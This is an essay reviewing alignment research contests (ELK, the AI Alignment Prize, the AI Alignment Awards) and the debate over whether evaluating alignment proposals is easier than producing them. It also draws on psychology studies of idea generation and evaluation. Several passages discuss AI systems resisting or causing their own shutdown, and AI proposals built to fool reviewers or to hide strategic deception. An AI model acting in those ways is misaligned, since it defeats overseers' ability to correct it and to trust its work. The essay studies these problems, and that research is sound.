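All of these accounts come from people who chose to write about their experience, and most of them had a reasonably good one. In the comments on the Alignment Research Center's first-round results, one entrant who didn't win a prize described fumbling through what seemed to be dead ends, and wasn't sure whether this was evidence about their fitness for the field.

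### What the prizes measured

ARC found most of the counterexamples to proposals itself. A new counterexample could earn money, but only as part of an entry that also contained a proposal, and ARC gave no separate figures for counterexamples. A reader who could find a counterexample to every proposal in the report but never thought of a new proposal had almost nothing to enter, so the contest produced no list of people good at finding counterexamples to compare with its list of people good at producing proposals.

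The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also judged entries by how well they stood up to its own objections, so a scheme could win because it was strong or because ARC had not yet thought of the right objection. ARC acknowledged that it had made many "fuzzy judgment calls", that its standards had shifted somewhat between the first and second halves of the contest, and that not winning a prize wasn't a consistent signal of a proposal's value.

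Entries weren't independent pieces of work either. David Dalrymple, who had won $5,000 for a proposal he made before the contest, estimated that he would have been only half as likely to have his idea if he hadn't read an earlier comment by Scott Viteri. He used the Shapley value to divide the credit. This method adds people to a group in every possible order and averages what each one contributes on joining. If Viteri comes first, he produces nothing that wins by himself. If he comes second, he raises the chance of the idea from 0.5 to 1. His share is therefore

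½ × 0 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.25,

and Dalrymple suggested that Alignment Research Center give Viteri a quarter of the prize, which he believed it did. The judges helped as well. Viteri, in *Abstraction, Agents, and ELK*, marks the changes he made to an earlier entry after Xu asked for them by email.

The participants had also selected themselves. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* reports that ARC worried good candidates were staying away because they overestimated how much experience they needed. Nobody counted the people who read the report, tried for a weekend and gave up. So the one-in-six figure describes only the proposals that people thought worth sending, and is weak evidence of how common the ability is.

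### The AI Alignment Prize

The AI Alignment Prize, an earlier contest with looser rules, began in November 2017 and asked for publicly posted technical, philosophical or strategic ideas about alignment. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano received over 40 entries in the first round and chose six winners (*Announcement*, 2018). They liked the entries enough to pay out $15,000 instead of the planned $5,000.

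The first prize went to Scott Garrabrant for *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which classifies the ways that optimising a stand-in for a goal can go wrong. This is closer to breaking proposals than building them, since it gives readers a set of failures to look for in other people's schemes. The judges said they weren't fans of John Maxwell's proposal, but they awarded him $2,000 because they found the accompanying philosophical ideas intriguing. It isn't clear that either entry would have qualified under the ELK contest's rules.

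The prize ran for three more rounds. Mowshowitz and Slepnev chose five winners from 37 entries in the second round. In the third, they paid two of the 12 participants (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2018). In the fourth, they received 10 entries and awarded four prizes totalling $20,000. The fourth-round winners were also mixed, with Alex Turner winning for a way of penalising an AI's impact on the world and Wei Dai winning partly for a post about two neglected problems. The organisers then ended the prize because they saw participation falling from round to round.

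About thirty fewer people entered the last round than the first. A commenter on the *Announcement* of the final results suggested that some may have given up because the winning work looked more polished than anything they could hope to produce, which is how the commenter had felt during the second round. If others felt the same way, the later rounds are even weaker evidence of how many people can have useful ideas, because those who left may have had good ideas but less practice at writing them up.

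Some of the work began before the prize existed. Garrabrant said in the comments to Mowshowitz and colleagues that about a fifth of his winning post had been in his drafts for months, and that he probably wouldn't have finished it without the prize. The prize seems to have led him to finish an idea more than to come up with one.

### The AI Alignment Awards

The AI Alignment Awards, announced in late 2022, set two narrower problems. One was goal misgeneralisation, where an AI stays capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. The other was the shutdown problem, which is how to design an AI that people can switch off. The organisers mainly wanted to find people who had never done alignment research. They asked for about 500 words and welcomed solutions, sharper definitions and newly identified difficulties. An old version of the rules gave a quarter of the marks for explaining the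 proposal's limitations, but the organisers replaced that version after a commenter quoted it.

The AI Alignment Awards received 118 submissions and gave seven final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000 and five honourable mentions of $1,000, though the announcement names or describes six honourable mentions. John Wentworth, one of the judges, wrote that Thane Ruthenis's proposal, which won $11,000, wasn't particularly promising, as Ruthenis recognised, but that it showed an unusually strong grasp of one part of the problem. He called another winner's idea interesting and new to him, but found little technical development of it. One prize went to a paper on using language models to write tests for other language models, which isn't an alignment proposal.

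Two entries on the shutdown problem are unusually clear examples of refuting and proposing. Maximilian Snyder, who won $11,000, proved that two desirable requirements conflict. Let U be a utility function that describes the goals the agent should pursue apart from shutdown.

- Sane pure bets: if actions A and B carry the same probability of shutdown, and A has the higher expected U, the agent prefers A to B.
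- Weak indifference: if A has the higher expected U given that shutdown happens, and also given that it doesn't, the agent prefers A to B.

Weak indifference expresses the idea that an agent shouldn't give up any utility to change the probability of being shut down. Snyder's proof uses a choice between four actions. These numbers are one example of such a choice:

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Expected U if shut down | Expected U if not | Overall expected U |
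|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9.0 |
| B | 90% | 2 | 8 | 2.6 |
| C | 10% | 1 | 7 | 6.4 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2.0 |

A and B have the same chance of shutdown, so by sane pure bets the agent prefers A to B. B beats C whether or not shutdown happens, so by weak indifference the agent prefers B to C. By the same two rules, it prefers C to D and D to A. These preferences are circular, so no coherent agent can meet both requirements.

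This is a counterexample to every proposal that promises both properties, including proposals that nobody has written yet. Nate Soares, who judged it, expected it to help people analyse future schemes, since they can ask which requirement a scheme gives up and how its author justifies that. Snyder had no solution, and the ELK contest counted counterexamples only alongside a proposal, so it isn't clear that he could have won anything there for a result like this.

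Elliott Thornley, who won the largest prize, did both the proposing and the evaluating in one entry. He first proved two theorems. Roughly, they imply that under certain conditions, a more useful agent will try to prevent or cause its own shutdown in more situations. He then examined each condition to find one that a designer could give up. He chose completeness, the assumption that an agent either prefers one of two options or is exactly indifferent between them. Without completeness, an agent can have a gap, meaning that it has no preference between two options and still has none when one of them is made slightly better. Thornley proposed training agents to have such gaps between any two futures in which people press the shutdown button at different times, so that the agents would have no reason to use resources to change that time. He also listed ways this might fail.

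Thornley's method resembles Christiano's repairs, except that Thornley worked from a theorem instead of a story. The theorem listed every assumption the difficulty depended on, so he could look for a way out by examining each one. The ELK builders had no such list. It seems plausible that proposing is hard partly because people lack a precise enough refutation to work from. If so, better refutations would make it easier to produce new proposals.

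Commenting on the AI Alignment Awards announcement, Sam Bowman said he thought the judgements would probably be fair, but warned that a large prize, subjective criteria and judges from a small community would look fishy to established researchers. The organisers replied that nobody had yet defined these problems well enough for precise grading. In 2023, the funder Open Philanthropy ran a contest for arguments that might change its views on AI timelines and risk, and said it could easily imagine another panel reasonably picking different winners.

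### People who won more than once

If proposing is a stable ability, the same people should win repeatedly, and a few have. Maxwell won money in both the AI Alignment Prize and the ELK contest. Demski shared a first prize with Garrabrant in the last round of the AI Alignment Prize, then won in the ELK contest with a scheme that uses the reporter to define interventions on the predictor. Ruthenis won in the ELK contest and again in the AI Alignment Awards.

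These cases are suggestive, but they don't show how strong the pattern is. Nobody has published a list of everyone who entered each contest, so we can't tell how often past winners entered again and lost. People who keep entering will also win more often than equally able people who enter once. The prizes were also for different things. Ruthenis won once for a scheme that forced ARC to find a new counterexample, and once for understanding a difficulty that his own proposal didn't overcome.

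## Is it easier to evaluate an alignment proposal than to produce one?

No entry in the ELK contest solved the problem, and a few standard counterexamples applied to most of them. This makes finding flaws in a proposal look much easier than producing one, but part of the apparent difference comes from the contest's rules.

A scheme s is sound if it meets the worst-case standard, meaning that it works in every world w in W, the set of possible worlds that the rules allow.

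| Task | What the person starts with | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Building | The problem | Find an s that works in every w |
| Refuting | A scheme s | Find one w in which s fails |
| Checking a refutation | A scheme s and a world w | Decide whether s fails in w |
| Proving soundness | A scheme s | Show that s works in every w |

These rules favour the breaker whenever a scheme is bad. Suppose a scheme must handle 50 independent difficulties, and the builder has a 95% chance of handling each one. The chance of handling them all is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. In the other 92% of cases, the builder has usually handled nearly all of them, but the breaker can still win by finding one world in which the scheme fails.

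The breaker still has to find a world in which the scheme fails. Almost anyone can do this if the scheme fails in half of the admissible worlds, but it might take years of attempts if the scheme fails only in one unusual world.

A breaker can prove that a scheme is unsound by finding one world where it fails. If the scheme is sound, the breaker will find no such world, but finding a world where the scheme works doesn't prove that it is sound. In computer science, a short piece of evidence can establish a "yes" answer to an NP problem or a "no" answer to a co-NP problem. If people can check refutations quickly, "is this scheme flawed?" is like an NP problem and "is this scheme sound?" is like a co-NP problem.

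### Leike's case

Jan Leike has argued for years that evaluation is easier. In OpenAI's alignment plan he wrote that evaluating alignment research is "substantially easier than producing it", a claim that *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* quotes and doubts. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, he adds everyday evidence to his example of NP. Employers can't spend as long judging a job as the employee spends doing it, yet they learn something about who is doing well. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours and four reviews take about 12 hours in total, yet two committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. Two committees can agree and both be wrong, and committees that reject most papers will often agree by chance, but the reviewers do seem to learn something in those 12 hours.

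The clearest example comes from software. Finding a bug in a large program is hard, but Leike argued in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), a workshop talk, that confirming one is much easier if somebody points to the faulty line and an input that triggers it. This is a convincing example of checking a bug that somebody has already found, but it doesn't show that finding bugs is easier than writing code. Leike says in the same talk that there is so much buggy code because people aren't very good at finding all the bugs.

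He also lists exceptions. It is easier to write your signature than to tell whether a given squiggle is your signature. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't test what is in the pills, so low-quality products often flood the market. Alignment proposals for systems that don't exist yet are similarly hard to test. The same problem arises in other fields when AI systems generate research ideas. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), nobody can check whether a hypothesis is correct when a system proposes it, so people or other models rate how novel and plausible it seems.

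Leike also argues that if evaluation weren't easier, human researchers would be in trouble too. Someone who solved alignment couldn't convince anybody else, and every AI developer would have to find the solution independently. This is a reason to hope that evaluation is easier, but not evidence that it is. In the comments on his earlier post, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, several people doubted that evaluating human proposals was comparable to evaluating AI ones. Human proposals may contain honest mistakes, but their authors don't usually select them for looking safe while being unsafe, so readers can rely partly on their trust in the author. One commenter worried instead that people would convince each other too easily, since informal arguments often look good but contain hidden flaws.

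### The halting problem

John Wentworth's post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* argues that NP is a misleading guide because it includes only problems whose solutions are easy to verify. For example, he says generation is easier when the problem is to produce a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops. Anybody can write such a program, for instance one that prints a word and ends, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it halts.

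Several readers replied that nobody needs a procedure that works for every program. A person evaluating an alignment proposal has only one proposal to judge, and the program that prints a word is as easy to verify as it was to write. The example matters for alignment only if somebody can produce a particular program or plan that is harder to verify than to produce.

Such cases exist in mathematics. One reader suggested multiplying two primes. Working out that 59 × 61 = 3,599 takes a few seconds, but someone who sees only 3,599 has to look for its factors to confirm that it is the product of two primes. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, the search could take longer than anyone has. The person who chose the primes can remove this difficulty by revealing them. A builder has nothing so simple to reveal, because showing that a scheme works in every world takes an argument that covers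 every world. Another reader in the same thread made this point about plans, saying that even when a plan contains no hidden message, seeing the plan doesn't make that easy to verify.

Christiano replied that evaluators don't have to judge hard cases. He compared Wentworth's example to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. It is easy to make a 12-inch pile and very hard to tell whether a 6.0000001-inch pile is tall enough, but whoever asked for the sand can ask for a taller pile. In the same way, an evaluator can send back any program that doesn't obviously halt. Rejecting unclear cases makes evaluation easier partly by making the builder's job harder, because a proposal then has to be both sound and easy to follow.

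It also works only if the evaluator notices that a case is hard. Wentworth answered that an adversary would look for cases that fool the evaluator completely. He added that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. He expected that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing a problem meant a death sentence. Christiano responded that nobody would be competent to write papers under a similar threat. His reply is fair, since a comparison should hold both jobs to the same standard. But the worst-case standard makes both jobs extremely hard, and the reviewing example doesn't show which would be harder.

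Christiano also claimed, more narrowly, that people can easily confirm a security hole once someone has found it, however hard it was to find. He had looked at results from a competition in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and he thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once they were pointed out. Wentworth replied that people mostly wouldn't notice the cases where this fails. He cited the unreliability of juries as evidence that people often can't follow a correct criticism. Another reader objected that jurors may not know the official criteria or may choose to ignore them.

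The evidence on checking seems to favour Christiano. But one reader asked how an AI that names problems one at a time would help, since people need to know that none are left.

### Proposals that only look good

An AI rewarded in training for proposals that human reviewers like will tend to produce such proposals whether or not they work. In the discussion under *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Wentworth used a counting argument to explain why this worried him. Among all possible ten-page documents, some would look like good alignment proposals to a reviewer, and some of those would also be good. Being good is an extra, complicated requirement, so he expected only an exponentially small fraction of the documents that look good to meet it.

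Another commenter illustrated this with made-up numbers. If 2²⁰⁰ possible proposals look promising and 2¹⁰⁰ of them are correct, then a promising proposal picked at random is correct with probability

2¹⁰⁰ / 2²⁰⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰,

which is practically zero. More time for evaluation would help, but perhaps not enough. A follow-up comment guessed that 2³⁰⁰ wrong or right ideas might persuade a reviewer during training, 2²⁵⁰ might persuade Christiano after a day's thought, and 2¹⁵⁰ might still persuade him after five years. If 2¹⁰⁰ of them are correct, the chance after five years is 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion.

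Picking proposals at random is the questionable step, because nobody writes them that way. Christiano pointed out that the argument applies equally to people, so it would imply that almost everything a person writes to look like good alignment work is persuasive but bad. He thought this was only partly true. The commenter who gave the numbers agreed that researchers trying to find the truth explore only a tiny part of the space of possible ideas, and that most of the persuasive ideas in that part are correct.

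So the counts matter less than how someone arrived at the proposal. Wentworth replied that people writing a proposal can see their own reasoning, so they can trust the process as well as the result. He thought this would help much less with an AI, whose real reasoning might be so unlike a person's that it would find it easier to fake a human-looking argument than to actually reason that way.

Christiano thought that whether it is easier to fool evaluators or to do good work depends on how long the evaluation lasts. He thought fooling people is obviously easier in a short evaluation, but he expected good work to quickly become easier in a long one where equally well-informed critics point out holes. He objected that Wentworth's argument would lead to the same conclusion for any evaluators who weren't basically perfect, and Wentworth agreed that this sounded like the crux.

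Cryptography gives some idea of how long an evaluation might take. In the same discussion, Christiano wrote that recognising a good cipher is clearly easier than inventing one. A commenter answered with the example of AES, a widely used encryption standard, and guessed that designing it took perhaps a tenth of the effort people had spent learning which attacks a good cipher must resist. The commenter added that nobody knows how to prove AES secure. The estimate is hard to interpret because the designers of AES also needed to know about those attacks, and there is no obvious way to divide the effort of learning about them between design and evaluation.

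### Evaluation with and without help

In the same discussion, Leike distinguished a strong claim from a weak one. The strong claim is that people without AI help can evaluate alignment proposals well enough never to accept a bad one. Rejecting good ones is acceptable, since an AI can produce more. If evaluators rejected nine good proposals in ten, generating ten times as many would make up for it, but generating more would not make up for accepting a bad one. If the strong claim were true, reinforcement learning from human feedback should in principle be enough to train an AI to do alignment research. Leike thought the claim was unlikely to be true, though he wasn't certain it would fail for the first systems that could do useful alignment work.

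The weak claim is that, with AI help, people can evaluate proposals better than they can produce them. Leike was fairly optimistic about this. The AI would try to refute a proposal and people would check its refutations. Checking is the part of evaluation for which there is the best evidence that it is easy.

In his talk, Leike described this as a series of levels. People can judge level-one tasks without help. They can judge level-two tasks with an assistant that does only level-one tasks, such as pointing out a possible bug that a person can then confirm. To judge level-three tasks, they need a level-two assistant, and they can judge that assistant's work only with help from a level-one assistant. Leike said he didn't know how people would tell which level a task belonged to. An AI might be better at telling, and could then behave well only on the levels where people could check its work.

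Results so far don't settle whether the weak claim is true. Leike's 2022 essay cites an experiment in which AI-written criticisms helped people find 50% more flaws in summaries, but the task wasn't hard for people to begin with. In *Alignment is not solved*, he reports that he and his colleagues at Anthropic spent much of 2025 on supervising hard tasks with no clear criteria and made little progress. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), the best model tested on judging AI safety research proposals agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

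### How much does it mean to survive twenty breakers?

We can estimate how much confidence a proposal earns by surviving criticism. Let p be the share of proposals that are sound, and q the chance that one breaker finds a flaw if there is one. If the breakers succeed or fail independently of each other, and nobody accepts a false refutation, the chance that a proposal is sound after n breakers have failed to refute it is

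p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ).

Suppose that 1% of proposals are sound and q is 0.3. An unsound proposal then survives five breakers with probability 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, so a survivor is sound with probability

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.17) ≈ 6%.

Of 10,000 proposals, 100 are sound and 9,900 are not. After 20 breakers, only about eight of the unsound ones remain, so about 93% of the remaining proposals are sound.

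Now suppose that 10% of the unsound proposals have flaws that none of these breakers can see. All 990 of them survive, along with about seven other unsound proposals that survive by luck and the 100 sound ones, so the chance that a survivor is sound falls from 93% to about 9%.

| Breakers who failed to refute it | Chance it is sound if breakers can see every flaw | Chance it is sound if 10% of unsound proposals have invisible flaws |
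|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 6% | 4% |
| 10 | 26% | 7% |
| 20 | 93% | 9% |
| 40 | Over 99.9% | 9% |

The numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on shared blind spots. Let b be the share of unsound proposals whose flaws are invisible to every breaker. However many breakers there are, the chance that a survivor is sound can't exceed

p / (p + (1 − p)b).

To reach 90% when p is 1%, b would have to be about 0.1%, or one unsound proposal in 900. When b is 10%, going from 20 breakers to 40 makes almost no difference, but adding different breakers who can see half of the previously invisible flaws raises the limit from 9% to 17%. If better building made 10% of proposals sound to begin with, the limit would be 53%, even with the original blind spots.

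This is roughly where Wentworth and Christiano disagree. Christiano expects long evaluations with good critics to reveal most flaws, which would make b small. Leike's weak claim is that AI assistants can make b small. Wentworth expects b to stay large, at least for fatal flaws. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he guesses that Christiano thinks verification is generally easy. Wentworth believes that most of the goods in his own house are worse than they need to be in ways that buyers don't notice, and he expects alignment work delegated to AI to go wrong in the same way.

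Some commenters replied that this wasn't Christiano's view. One said Christiano claimed only that verification is easier than generation. On this reading, a hidden fault in a refrigerator doesn't count against the claim unless building a better refrigerator would be easier than noticing the fault. Wentworth answered that delegation fails if there is even one property that people can't verify and that an AI system must have to avoid killing them. One of his examples is that the system isn't strategically deceiving people.

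Both sides could be right, because the refrigerator comparison is about effort and Wentworth's answer is about whether the result is good enough to rely on. Evaluating a proposal could take far less effort than producing it, and a proposal that passes could still have a 91% chance of being unsound. Someone deciding whether to use a proposal needs to know how far to rely on the evaluation, not how much effort it took.

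Proposals from AI systems may have a larger b than human ones. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that training on human approval would concentrate an AI's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. If this raised b from 10% to 50% in the example, the limit would fall from 9% to 2%. They also expect AI systems to make mistakes unlike human ones, which reviewers may struggle to recognise, and to make more correlated mistakes because they share training data and parameters. A commenter on *Alignment is not solved* similarly argued that human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes, and that this would fail if one model, or a few closely related ones, did most of the research.

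These arguments are about what is likely to happen, and nobody has measured b for alignment proposals. Measuring it directly would require knowing about flaws that every breaker had missed. In his talk, Leike suggests a partial substitute, planting flaws in answers and running a randomised trial to see whether people find them with and without AI help. This could show that a particular group has blind spots, but it would provide less evidence about natural flaws, since whoever plants a flaw has to think of it first.

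### Difficulty and ability

We could learn only about difficulty from b, even if its value were reliable. The numbers in the example could be the same whether the best builders were the best breakers or the worst.

The difficulty of evaluating a proposal is also weak evidence about the skills that went into it. Carlsmith notes that his definition of conceptual research doesn't depend on the cognitive skills used to produce it. Two proposals could therefore take the same kind of thinking to invent, even if an experiment could settle whether one works and people could only argue about the other.

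## Do psychological tests separate producing ideas from evaluating them?

Nobody seems to have tested the same people on both building and refuting alignment proposals. But psychologists have compared similar pairs of tasks for decades, usually with everyday problems such as thinking of uses for a brick.

### How to show that two abilities differ

The usual starting point is the correlation between two tests, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and is about 0 when high scorers on one test do no better than anyone else on the other. Because noise lowers r, psychologists also estimate each test's reliability, which is roughly the correlation between two equivalent versions of the same test. If the reliabilities are R₁ and R₂, the correlation they would expect from error-free tests is

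corrected r = r / √(R₁ × R₂).

Suppose a test of building has a reliability of 0.60, a test of refuting has a reliability of 0.50, and the scores correlate at 0.30. The corrected correlation is

0.30 / √(0.60 × 0.50) ≈ 0.55.

Two tests this noisy would correlate at only about 0.55 even if they measured the same ability, so 0.30 is more than half the maximum. Psychologists have no agreed cut-off, but many would take a correlation below about 0.85, after correcting for noise, as a sign that the tests measure two abilities.

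The correction also magnifies chance errors. With 100 people, an observed correlation of 0.30 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.11 to 0.47. The correction widens this to about 0.20 to 0.86, so the abilities could be anywhere from weakly to very strongly related.

Researchers also check whether success at the two tasks has different predictors. If knowledge of machine learning predicted success at refuting proposals but not at building them, that would suggest two abilities, even if the two scores were moderately correlated. A related method, factor analysis, groups tests whose scores are correlated. But tests can also fall into different groups because of their format. If one test requires an essay and the other a choice between options, good writers will have an advantage only on the essay.

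### Judging how original an idea is

Psychologists usually measure idea production with divergent-thinking tests, which ask for as many responses as possible to an open question, such as what an abstract line drawing could represent. They count the responses and score how unusual they are. To measure evaluation, as Guo (2021) explains in *Cross-Cultural Differences in Divergent Thinking and Evaluative Skill*, they first establish how original each idea in a collection is, using ratings or the number of people who thought of it. Other people then rate the same ideas, and their scores depend on how closely their ratings match this standard.

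The psychologist Mark Runco ran many of the early studies, and his results varied. According to Guo's review, he found in 1991 that children who did better at divergent thinking also judged ideas better. He and a colleague later found that university students who did better at divergent thinking were better judges of their own ideas, but not of other people's. Another of his studies found no relationship between how many ideas children had and how accurately they judged ideas. A different team found that high-school students with more original ideas were worse at judging other people's.

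Guo, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Divergent Thinking and Evaluative Skill*, combined 96 results from 20 studies with 3,019 participants. The average correlation between scores for producing ideas and scores for evaluating them was 0.13 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.20), which means that one accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other.

Unreliable tests probably can't explain a correlation as low as 0.13. Correcting for the reliabilities in the earlier example would raise it only to 0.24. For the corrected correlation to reach 0.85, both tests would need reliabilities of around 0.15, which would make them close to useless. So these studies are fairly good evidence that having ideas and recognising original ones are different abilities.

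The tests measured appraising, though, and only part of it. A participant got full marks for rating an original idea as highly original, even if the idea wouldn't work. Nobody had to find a flaw in an idea or decide whether someone else's objection was sound.

In the combined data, the relationship was stronger when people judged their own ideas. Guo's explanation is that people understand their own thinking better than other people's. But people don't necessarily judge their own ideas well. In *Metacognitive Prediction of Creative Performance in Divergent Thinking* (2026), participants could predict the number and variety of their ideas better than chance, but they couldn't predict their originality. In *Semantic Memory Structure and Self-Evaluation of Creativity*, Skurnik and Kenett (2026) also found that people's assessments of their own ideas often differed from the objective scores.

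Evaluation may not be a single ability either. *Evaluative skill in the creative process* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared American and Chinese participants and found that skill at judging ideas split into two factors, depending on the task the ideas came from. In Guo's thesis, which compared 341 American students with 345 Chinese students, the Americans produced more ideas about line drawings, and more original ones, but were no better at judging such ideas. If judging uses for objects and judging interpretations of drawings are partly separate skills, neither test is likely to predict well who can appraise a training scheme.

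### Choosing the best of one's own ideas

Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe (2006), in *Productivity is not enough*, tested whether groups that produce more ideas also choose better ones. They found no difference in the quality of the ideas chosen by more and less productive groups, and the choices were not significantly better than chance.

Rietzschel's doctoral thesis, *From Quantity to Quality* (2005), details an experiment with the same design and results. He assigned 138 Amsterdam students to groups of three and asked for ideas to improve teaching in their psychology department. Some groups worked together. In the others, the members worked in separate rooms, and he combined their ideas afterwards. Everyone then chose the four best ideas, as a group or individually. A trained rater scored every idea from 1 to 5 for originality and feasibility, and Rietzschel counted an idea as good if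 it scored above average on both. The figures for chosen ideas cover the top three choices in each of the 42 groups he analysed.

| Average per group | Worked separately | Worked together |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 57 | 27 |
| Good ideas | 13.1 | 4.2 |
| Originality of all ideas | 1.56 | 1.40 |
| Originality of chosen ideas | 1.50 | 1.55 |
| Feasibility of all ideas | 3.69 | 3.94 |
| Feasibility of chosen ideas | 3.85 | 3.77 |

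The number of good ideas a group had was almost unrelated to the originality (r = 0.02) or feasibility (r = 0.09) of the ideas it chose. We would expect this if people chose at random. Someone who picks blindly from 60 ideas, 12 of them good, is as likely to get a good one as someone who picks from 30 ideas, 6 of them good. The students were still generally satisfied with their choices, and the groups that worked together were the most satisfied.

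These correlations are weaker evidence about ability than they seem. If everyone chooses more or less at random, differences in the quality of their choices are mostly luck, which won't correlate with anything. With only 42 groups, a correlation of 0.02 is also compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.3. The experiment does show that the students were bad at this kind of evaluation, however many good ideas they had.

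The reason may be that they used the wrong criteria. *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Stroebe, Nijstad and Rietzschel, 2014) reports that people prefer feasible ideas to original ones, and *After the brainstorm* (Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe, 2009) concludes from several experiments that using the right selection criteria is essential. If so, some of what looks like a lack of ability comes from the choice of criteria. The ELK rules give alignment researchers unusually explicit criteria, but no way to tell which of two unbroken proposals is more promising.

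The students also worked differently from Christiano, who alternates between proposing a scheme and attacking it. Some of Rietzschel's groups were free to mix producing ideas with choosing among them, but all of them finished producing ideas before they started choosing.

### Rejecting one's own argument

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tested whether people judge an argument differently when they think it is someone else's. They gave 237 Americans five logic problems online. Participants chose one of five answers to each and wrote an argument for it. They then saw each problem again, with their previous answer alongside an answer and argument attributed to another participant, and could change their minds.

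For one problem, Trouche and colleagues told each participant that he or she had given a different answer, and presented the participant's real answer and argument as the other person's. About half of the participants later said they had noticed the switch, and the researchers excluded them from the main results. A second experiment, with 174 people, produced similar figures.

| Participants who missed the switch | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
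|---|---|---|
| Number analysed | 108 | 86 |
| Rejected their own argument | 56% | 58% |
| Rejected it when their real answer was wrong | 66% | 69% |
| Rejected it when their real answer was right | 41% | 43% |

The second experiment began by asking for a quick, intuitive answer, to test whether writing an argument then led people to correct their mistakes. It mostly didn't. People changed 17% of their wrong answers and 13% of their right ones, which is not a significant difference. When they saw the same argument presented as someone else's, they were much better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

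Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* suggests that many participants who missed the switch may not have been paying much attention to the logic problems or to their own answers, since those who noticed it tended to be good at the problems. But inattention alone wouldn't explain why the participants who missed the switch rejected wrong answers more often than right ones.

The design allows another explanation. When a participant's real answer was wrong, the researchers attributed the right answer to them. The participant could then reject their own bad argument by recognising the better of the two answers, without finding a flaw in the argument.

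This is mostly a test of checking, since the argument is in front of the participant and is short enough to assess in a minute or two. It also doesn't compare abilities across people. Somebody could have one general reasoning ability and use less of it on their own arguments. The worry is that builders could see what is wrong with a scheme but don't look hard enough because it is theirs. Yudkowsky wants builders to find the flaws in their own schemes, and these results suggest why that might be difficult. They also suggest that a second person could help without being cleverer than the builder.

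### Do different things predict the two?

Sternberg, Moravek and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Impact and Its Role in Scientific Reasoning*, tested 75 students at a selective American university on tasks closer to research. The students generated hypotheses, designed experiments, drew conclusions from data, and invented studies that they thought could have a high impact. They also judged from titles how much impact published studies had had, which the researchers measured by citations. Finally, they took two tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar abstract problems, such as continuing a series of numbers.

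Inventing studies belonged to the same factor as the other scientific reasoning tasks, while the intelligence tests formed a second factor. Judging impact fell between the two. In the same group's earlier work, judging impact sometimes formed a factor with an intelligence test and sometimes stood alone. This is some evidence that producing research ideas differs from appraising research. However, 75 people is a small sample for factor analysis, and citation counts are a doubtful measure of quality.

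Another of the group's earlier experiments used the task most similar to refutation. Students watched science lectures and had to explain what was wrong with the teaching. Their scores formed a factor with the scientific reasoning tasks, not with the intelligence tests, so finding flaws appeared closer to producing hypotheses and experiments than to solving abstract problems. However, the students were criticising teaching rather than a scientific argument, and the lecturers had included the flaws deliberately.

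This pattern fits the view that refuting resembles building more than appraising does. To generate hypotheses, the student has to think of another explanation for the same observations, much as the ELK breaker had to realise that a human simulator would give the same answers in training as a direct translator.

The difference in format could also be responsible. Most of the scientific reasoning tasks asked students to come up with an answer, while the impact task gave them titles to judge. When Sternberg's group turned the reasoning questions into multiple choice, the scores became more closely related to fluid intelligence. But format is also part of the difference between the tasks, because a breaker has to come up with counterexamples rather than choose them from a list.

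Studies of more basic mental processes have also found some different predictors. In *Assessing the role of attentional inhibition and cognitive flexibility* (2026), the ability to ignore distractions predicted the originality of people's ideas, but not their number or variety. The researchers interpret originality as the evaluative side of divergent thinking, because people have to filter out their obvious ideas. This interpretation is debatable because the participants were producing ideas, and the study didn't measure how well they judged them. *Subjective valuation as a domain-general process in creative thinking* (2025) found evidence that people use a general process to value ideas across several kinds of creative task, but left open whether producing ideas is equally general.

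### Intelligence and knowledge

One could argue that these differences are minor, and that people who are intelligent and know the subject will be good at both tasks. Gerwig, Miroshnik and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking*, combined 112 studies with 34,610 participants and found a correlation of 0.25 between intelligence and divergent thinking. If intelligence were the only thing that producing and judging ideas had in common, the correlation between them would be

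0.25 × (correlation between intelligence and judging ideas).

If intelligence alone explained the observed correlation of 0.13 between producing and judging ideas, it would have to correlate with judging ideas at 0.52. That seems high, given that Guo's review cites several studies that found no significant correlation between accuracy at judging ideas and tests of critical thinking or of finding single correct answers. Even if the correlation were that high, intelligence would explain only the small overlap between the two abilities. Its correlation of 0.25 with divergent thinking accounts for about 6% of the variation in divergent thinking, so most of what makes someone good at these tests must be something else.

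The evidence that knowledge matters is stronger. *Pathways to scientific creativity* (2026), which pooled existing studies into one statistical model, found that scientific knowledge played a central part in scientific creativity, while divergent thinking had only a limited direct association with it. Tests about bricks and line drawings largely remove the influence of knowledge, because everyone knows enough to answer them. In alignment, people need to understand the ELK report both to propose a scheme that meets its rules and to refute one.

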